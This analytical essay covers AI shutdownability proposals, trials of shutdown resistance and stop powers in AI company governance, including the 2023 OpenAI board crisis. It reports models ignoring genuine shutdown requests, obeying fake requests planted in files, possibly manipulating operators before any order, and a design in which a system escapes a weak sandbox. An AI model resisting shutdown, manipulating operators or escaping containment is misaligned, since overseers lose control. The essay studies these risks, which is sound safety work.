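The Second Theorem assumes that, given any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or rates them equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping that assumption. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint. If they rated pistachio and plain mint equal, they would choose mint chocolate chip over pistachio too.

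Thornley wants agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. By "preference" he means a pattern of choice, so an agent lacks a preference if it chooses at random. With some further conditions, such an agent acts as a person might who was certain she couldn't affect when she would die. She would pursue her aims but use no resources to postpone death. Thornley argues that even an agent whose only aim was to make paperclips would then have no reason to resist shutdown.

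Designers train this behaviour by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and hiding the agent's earlier choices from it, so that it does best by choosing at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) developed a reward function for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and Thornley says it worked well in simple agents.

One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. It might trade mint ice cream with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with. To prevent this, the agent might fill the gaps. Thornley replies that it can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley thinks it is enough that designers can train agents to do it.

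Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents perform worse. He describes a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which lets it collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a fully neutral one does so only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents of this kind, recognise the problem, and Thorstad reads their work as a deliberate compromise. Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to make a system that does what people want or one that reliably doesn't resist shutdown.

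### Putting the order first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the agent's interest in its task but ranks obedience above it. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 101, a system that compares the two keeps working. If obedience is worth 1,000 instead, a task worth more than that still outweighs the order. With lexical priority, the system compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

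The preference also has to depend on what the person says. A system with a fixed preference would try to bring about its own shutdown or prevent it, whichever it favoured. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this dependence is simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

Giving shutdown absolute priority can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues warn that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Applying the priority only once an order is given should reduce this risk, since the system has nothing to obey before then. After an order, safety still depends on how the designers defined shutting down. A system running heavy machinery could endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls at once.

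### A system that aims at its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. Its second goal is to do useful work if it can't shut itself down. The designers place the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability could escape, reach an off button, and switch itself off. A system too weak to escape does useful work instead. The outer sandbox surrounds both the inner one and the button, and is as strong as the designers can make it. If unrestricted web access would be dangerous, for example, they could set up a website that triggers a shutdown when the system visits it.

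A system that wants only to shut down is fairly safe but not very useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes, which is why Conitzer adds the second goal. Soares and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a system that can't reach its button might do harm on purpose so that someone else presses it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who present an earlier version of the idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider this problem less serious than it looks because a system with access to its own button will press it. That reply is weaker for a system that is clever enough to threaten people but still can't get out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer answers that such a sandbox is too strong, because any ability to manipulate people should also provide a way out, though he accepts that designers may misjudge this.

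Conitzer also sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous system. The proof assumes that the designers foresee every dangerous ability, that they test a weaker system capable of escaping before they build a dangerous one, that this weaker system presses the button, and that people then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer especially doubts the last assumption. After a shutdown, the owners might restart the system and make the button harder to reach, particularly if they had come to depend on the system. This would be much like a collapse, because the concern would remain unresolved and the safeguard would be weaker. Conitzer replies that a restart could be reasonable after careful study, and that the same temptation arises with any method that relies on shutdown. He offers the proposal as an addition to other safeguards.

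### What staged trials can show

In controlled trials, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These trials show that the behaviour is possible and let researchers compare models under the same conditions, but they don't establish how often it would occur in ordinary use, or whether it would occur when lives were at stake. Thorstad points out that a leading study used a single task with no significant harm at stake. When researchers at Google DeepMind gave three models clearer instructions in that task, the resistance disappeared. Some of what looked like resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

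In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more situations by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests during software repairs and 3.6 per cent during command-line tasks. For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the rate was 0.9 per cent during repairs and 11.7 per cent during command-line tasks, so compliance in one kind of work is weak evidence of compliance in another.

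The models in these tests could check a digital signature to confirm who had sent a shutdown request. In an earlier round without signatures, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 per cent of requests during command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check the sender. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. Some non-compliance may therefore be caution about impostors, which is compatible with corrigibility because corrigibility applies only to requests from authorised people. But some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine.

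Even a perfect test score does not rule out failures. In a third setting, which used recordings of real software developers at work, four models each complied with all 3,000 requests they received. If the responses were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1 per cent. But the requests came from only 50 recordings, and if a model tends to respond the same way throughout a recording, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

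A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Based only on the text before the shutdown request, the average estimate was 43 per cent for the developer recordings and over 90 per cent for the two standard benchmarks. Including the shutdown exchange raised the figure for the developer recordings to 79 per cent. But the judges gave genuine transcripts from ordinary use an average of 81 per cent, so a score that high is weak evidence of a test. The estimates also don't show what the tested models themselves had noticed. Realistic recordings probably make a test harder to recognise, but these scores don't show that a model behaved as it would outside one.

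The tests also begin only when a shutdown request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant.

### Before and after the order

Opposition to a board usually organises after the board acts, when staff and investors have to judge whether enough others will join. A machine that can predict a shutdown can act before anyone gives the order, and it doesn't have to persuade colleagues first. Perez sees this ability to act strategically against interruption as what sets AI agents apart from older things people have needed to stop. The contrast isn't absolute, since a chief executive can fill a board with allies years in advance.

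Resistance before the order doesn't count as a collapse, because the operator never orders a stop, or orders one that has no effect. It may also be harder to notice than a collapse. A board that loses a public fight knows its power has weakened, but if a machine talks an operator out of ordering a shutdown, the operator may believe the power is intact.

Human pressure can also weaken a machine's reason to defer. In the off-switch game, an operator who leaves a harmful system running because customers would be furious has made an error, just like one who misjudges the evidence. If this happens often, the operator's error rate, e, rises and the robot learns less from being left on. Corrigibility wouldn't remove that pressure, because even if a machine shut down the moment its operator asked, the people who relied on it could still force the operator to turn it back on.

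## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But by the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving.

### Who could dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donations would bring in, so it created a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit owned a small company that managed both the partnership and a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. The nonprofit's directors therefore governed the whole group. This arrangement lasted until OpenAI restructured in 2025.

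Investors and employees could receive a share of the profits, up to a cap, but they had no vote on who ran the company. They signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission, making advanced AI benefit humanity, came before their returns. One agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Under terms OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

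The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a fellow director without notice or a formal meeting. In November 2023 the board had six members, so four votes were enough. The members were Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

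### The five days

On Friday, Sutskever and the three independent directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had done so because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

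On Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent Altman a message from Microsoft's top lawyer. The lawyer had drawn up papers, ready to file on Monday morning, for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and the rest of OpenAI's team. This became public only years later, when GeekWire went through more than 200 court documents. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, which summarises GeekWire's report, puts the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion.

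On Sunday, Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati, who had been pressing for his reinstatement, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then publicly committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

On Monday, staff circulated a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman return. If the directors refused, the signatories said they might leave for Microsoft, which "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the South China Morning Post. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports about 500 signatures when the letter appeared and more than 700 by the afternoon. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by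 The Irish Times, gives the count at the end of the day as 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent. Other outlets gave slightly different totals, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

Sutskever was among the signatories. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, and on Monday he apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. That left three directors holding out. A person close to the talks told the Financial Times that the three were prepared to find out whether staff would quit. Meanwhile, investors were looking into legal action, and OpenAI's customers had begun calling its rivals.

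On Tuesday 21 November the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, though he and Brockman did not at first get their board seats back, and he agreed to an investigation into what had happened. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff on his return, published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

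### What came out later

Within two weeks of the removal, Toner said that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. She denied that it was a fight over AI safety between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry, as many early reports had described it. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, interviewing dozens of people and collecting more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

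The lawyers found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The directors had also acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal was within the board's discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

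OpenAI released only this summary, so outsiders cannot check it against the evidence. The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, also owed their seats to the settlement that restored Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Some of that evidence emerged through a lawsuit in which the main participants testified under oath. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had deserved dismissal.

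Part of Sutskever's October 2025 testimony is public in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had wanted Altman replaced for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly to Altman. Several directors then left for unrelated reasons. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email.

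Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He had since learned that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way".

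Toner and McCauley testified at the trial. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman rejected that description. But Murati backed part of the memo under oath. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that this was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

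Her testimony complicates WilmerHale's finding about safety, because one of the alleged lies concerned a safety check. The directors may well have acted over honesty, with no particular product in mind, but they couldn't oversee safety without being able to trust what they were told about safety checks. The memo appears to cover the same episode, and there Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed it.

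None of these witnesses is neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. When he testified, Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and assumed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers.

### Why the dismissal failed

The directors explained their decision badly in public and little better in private. Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he had no warning and could not get clear answers from them afterwards. He described that weekend as "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If the directors had given Murati, the other executives and Nadella a documented account on Friday morning, some of them might have defended the decision or at least waited.

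But giving notice was also risky. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear. A warning to Microsoft on Thursday might have reached Altman by the evening. A fuller explanation also might not have been enough. Altman was still chief executive when witnesses repeated the detailed allegations in court in 2026, although this is weak evidence because much of the staff had changed and nobody was asking them to choose sides.

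The lack of a committed successor did more obvious damage. The board went through two interim chiefs in five days. The first, Murati, spent her time in the job trying to bring Altman back, even though she had supplied much of the case against him. She may have thought that the complaints were true but that the company would fall apart without him. Sutskever said much the same when he explained why he signed the letter. By Sutskever's account, the board also held a brief call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Directors with a settled plan would probably not have been discussing a merger a day or two after the dismissal. For the dismissal to hold, they needed a successor who had agreed beforehand to defend it and whom the other executives would follow.

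Staff also had money at stake. When the board acted, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Thrive also led the investors' campaign for Altman's return. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter would have meant more if its signatories had not been hoping to profit. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Sutskever also held a stake, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing it. Comparing how readily employees with a lot to sell and those with little signed would show almost nothing, because only 23 employees did not sign. The board could at least have removed the financial motive by waiting until the sale closed, or by getting the buyers to promise to proceed whoever was in charge.

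Microsoft's offer is the best supported of these explanations because of its timing. Resistance began before the offer. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, and the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. But the mass threat to leave came the morning after Microsoft's public commitment, and the signatories cited that commitment. As the model of revolts predicts, the offer of another job makes joining less risky. The $25 billion in the court filings suggests that the offer was serious, since it would come to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees if all of it went to them.

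Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. On that Monday he also said he would back Altman whether Altman returned to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore help the revolt without having to demand that the board reverse its decision.

There is much less evidence that Microsoft used its control of OpenAI's computing as a threat. Nadella said he had tried to reassure customers that their services would continue, which doesn't suggest a plan to cut OpenAI off. But Microsoft's computing still made its job offer useful, because researchers who train large models need enormous numbers of chips and few employers had them. Salesforce's chief executive could offer only to match OpenAI researchers' pay, as he did that Monday. The board would have been in a stronger position if Microsoft had agreed in advance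 not to recruit OpenAI's staff during a dispute over its leadership.

The board may have had a weak case. It relied heavily on one executive's screenshots, and Sutskever knew of no attempt by the directors to interview the other people named in the memo. This weakness can't have caused the revolt directly, because nearly all the staff signed without having seen the memo and so couldn't judge its evidence. It probably contributed by keeping the board silent, since directors who had not checked their allegations would have found it risky to publish them. An outside investigation before the vote would have given the directors findings to show people, or persuaded them not to vote.

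These causes probably reinforced one another. The board's silence left staff with no reason to defend it, and Microsoft made it safe for them to oppose the board. If Murati had supported the directors, they might have had more time, but by Monday they had neither a chief executive the staff would follow nor a public argument for their decision.

### Applying the test for collapse

The stated concern was Altman's candour with the board. Nobody had resolved it when he returned on 21 November, because the new directors did not hire the law firm WilmerHale until 8 December. The firm confirmed that the announcement accurately described the old board's reasons, but the published summary of its review does not state whether Altman had been candid. The case therefore meets the first part of the test.

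The second is too, because the letter and Microsoft's offer would not have happened if the directors had left Altman in place. This holds even though Altman and his allies helped to organise the pressure, since they were also reacting to the dismissal.

The third part depends on who held the power. The answer is clear if it was the four directors who voted to remove Altman, because three of them lost their seats. The answer is less certain if it was the board as an institution. The new board had the same legal right to dismiss Altman, and there is no known later occasion when it had grounds to do so but held back.

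Even so, there are signs that the institution lost independence. Altman helped choose the people who would supervise him. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes a text conversation that month in which he, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board. The title quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer objecting to one candidate, Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. The removal counts as a collapse on the first reading and very probably on the second.

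### The case for the reversal

The board's authority collapsed, but many people at OpenAI believed the result was right. The executives knew the company far better than the independent directors did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, but others had the information and therefore the real authority. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, changed his mind within three days, and WilmerHale's lawyers later concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

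The directors also seemed prepared to let OpenAI be destroyed. When the executives warned that this would happen and that it was inconsistent with the company's mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but that this was not one of them. If the directors had no urgent danger to point to, it is hard to see how destroying the company over a loss of trust would have served its mission.

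Aprill and colleagues defend the directors. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, ahead of the staff's wishes and the investors' returns. A director who can't get straight answers from a chief executive can't tell whether that purpose is being served. On this view, the directors acted responsibly even if they misjudged Altman. Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman had gathered so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge of the company.

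The evidence supports much of both positions. Murati's testimony is strong evidence that the directors had reason to worry, and Sutskever's is equally strong evidence that they had not checked their concerns. The reversal did not correct that mistake as an appeal court would, by hearing the evidence before deciding. Altman got his job back seventeen days before anyone hired the lawyers to investigate. Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter to save the company, which is a good reason to end a fight but has no bearing on whether Altman had lied. Most of the people who forced the reversal had no way of knowing whether they were right about him, though they may have been.

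### How often dismissals fail

The case shows that a dismissal can fail even when the board has full legal power to make it, but it is very weak evidence of how often dismissals fail. It is famous because the dismissal failed, so it is not a random sample. Even if it were, one reversal in one trial would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 2.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

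A proper base rate would require counting all dismissed chief executives, including the many whose departures caused no trouble and made no news. It would also need to distinguish reversals from later returns. Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a struggle with its board and came back in 1997, but no revolt forced the board to reverse its decision, so his return was not a collapse of the board's authority.

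OpenAI was also unusual in that its independent directors owned none of it, its staff could easily find other jobs, and one of the world's richest firms wanted to hire them all. The board's silence, the share sale and the job offer all fell within the same five days, so this case alone cannot establish which of them the board could have survived. Dismissals of popular founders where one of these was missing would be more informative, such as a dismissal at a company whose staff were just as angry but had no other employer waiting.

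## Stop powers in company documents since 2023

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was soon reinstated. Since then OpenAI has rebuilt its legal structure, and Anthropic has had to describe its own in detail to sell shares to the public. The two companies' charters, filings and safety policies mostly specify who may halt a release or a training run, or dismiss a chief executive, but they are often less clear about who may revoke those powers.

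### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Only the Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive.

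The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. Both obtained commitments before letting it proceed. Delaware's terms, which Attorney General Kathy Jennings published that month, require the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also notify her before making significant changes to its governance.

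The same terms cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, though he may attend the Group's board meetings. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. If the company obeyed a private order to halt a release, that would be good evidence that the committee has real authority, but outsiders would not learn of it.

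When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Jennings's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not. Two independent directors can object to a decision by the Group's board, but they can't outvote the colleagues who made it.

The undertakings give the Foundation what the 2023 board lacked, a public official with a declared interest in its rights. In Weingast's terms, she is a potential defender of the rule. But she can defend only a legal right, and nobody disputed the board's legal right in 2023. The undertakings don't cover what happens if the staff threaten to leave or a large investor offers to hire them.

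### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave power over its board to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it.

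According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It can also remove them. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's share-offering documents expressly deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to halt a release would have to persuade their directors to do it, or replace them.

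Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under unpublished terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, describes a narrower right. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trustees can act through their directors. The two accounts are compatible if the Trust blocks decisions through those directors.

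A vote to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be close. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. If all three of those directors backed him, removing him could require all four of the Trust's directors. OpenAI's board also needed every vote it had in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever soon changed sides. Anthropic's trustees could replace a director who wavered, if they acted fast enough. But Zinner notes that one of their four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so they may not be able to fill it freely.

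For much of 2026 the Trust had fewer than four directors. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. loops reported that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had wanted to halt a release and the other three had objected.

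The existing trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors there, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, so the Trust's own power let the company give its president a seat on the committee. Advance notice gives management time to object to new trustees, though not a veto.

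### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic always intended a large enough majority of stockholders to be able to bypass the trustees. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, records the thresholds in an older charter. From November 2025, changing the Trust took either 85 per cent of all voting power or a route that required 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock.

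By October 2026 the charter contained no such override. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that any power to dissolve the Trust lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The public offering changed the balance again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares, creates a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. A company belonging to seven co-founders holds the share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven can direct its vote. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the ordinary stockholders' votes. The general vote fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas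 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public investors will generally not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

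That is much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board, but at Anthropic it would have a lawful way to win. Requiring the employees' votes protects the Trust from the founders acting alone. How much protection it gives depends on whether staff would side with trustees they hardly know against the people who hired them. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive. Trustees who expect to lose such a vote have a reason to avoid any action that would lead to one.

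The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at Anthropic, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which companies once used to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but regards it as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust's four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

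### Anthropic's promise to pause

A board can vote to halt work at any time, and a safety policy can commit a company in advance to halting at a particular point. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If capabilities outpaced the safeguards, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

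Anthropic also committed in its 2023 policy to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The October 2024 version added procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, and exercises to make sure the company was ready to carry them out.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The company had never announced a pause under the commitment. Either the trigger never occurred or Anthropic always judged that its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic made that judgement itself. The withdrawal was not a collapse, because nobody had ordered a stop. Anthropic didn't need permission from anyone outside the company to make the change. Under the earlier policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the Trust.

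The new version sets out safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own goals, and regular risk reports with some external review. Some of its commitments depend on competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Version 3.4, in force since July, has the same main parts.

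Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Whether pausing alone backfires depends on how much of the paused work rivals take over. Suppose Anthropic does 30 per cent of frontier work, and each unit of rivals' work carries twice the risk of Anthropic's. The total risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. If Anthropic pauses and rivals take over all its work, the risk rises to 2.0. If they take over only a third, it falls to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With these numbers, pausing alone reduces risk as long as rivals take over less than half. Customers can switch quickly, which supports Anthropic's argument, but rivals also need chips and researchers to expand, and getting them may take longer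 than the pause lasts. The calculation also omits any safety work Anthropic would do during the pause and any pressure its example would put on other companies.

One of Anthropic's directors defended the change as a choice against "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them beforehand to ignore his orders to untie him. Anthropic's policy had no one in the sailors' role, because the board that made the promise could also cancel it. Kydland and Prescott's case for binding rules concerns this situation.

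Critics disagreed about how much harm the withdrawal did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He still thinks it more honest to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His objection matters for a stop authority because people can't rally behind a trigger if they can't see when it has occurred.

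In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, without having promised to do so. Because the company chose this restriction itself, it is weak evidence about how Anthropic would respond if its trustees or safety staff demanded a stop that its executives opposed. Mowshowitz interprets the share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes any broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

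### Other developers' promises

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a firmer trigger than Anthropic's current policy. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, OpenAI must halt further development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board may reverse their decisions. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall danger.

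In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. The September 2025 version relies mainly on review before release. Staff write a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before a general release. Google also argues that one company's security measures do much less good unless the whole field adopts them. All three companies thus make some commitments depend on what competitors do.

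Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 has no such condition in its pause clause. It commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, until better methods become available. Microsoft would decide for itself whether it had found such a risk.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and success at its task. The draft demands corrigibility, in that a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail if it could finish only by getting round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

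The table compares the main powers. "None known" in the last column means that no public commitment to rehearse that power is known.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Who can revoke it | Used? | Rehearsal required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI Group's board | Board's judgement | The Foundation, by replacing directors | In 2023, under the old structure; reversed | None known |
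| Halt an OpenAI release | Safety and Security Committee | Committee's judgement, even below risk thresholds | The Foundation's board, within its undertakings to the attorneys general | Chair declined to say | None known |
| Halt development at OpenAI | Company leaders; board may overrule | "Critical" capability without specified safeguards | OpenAI, by changing its framework | No announced use | None known |
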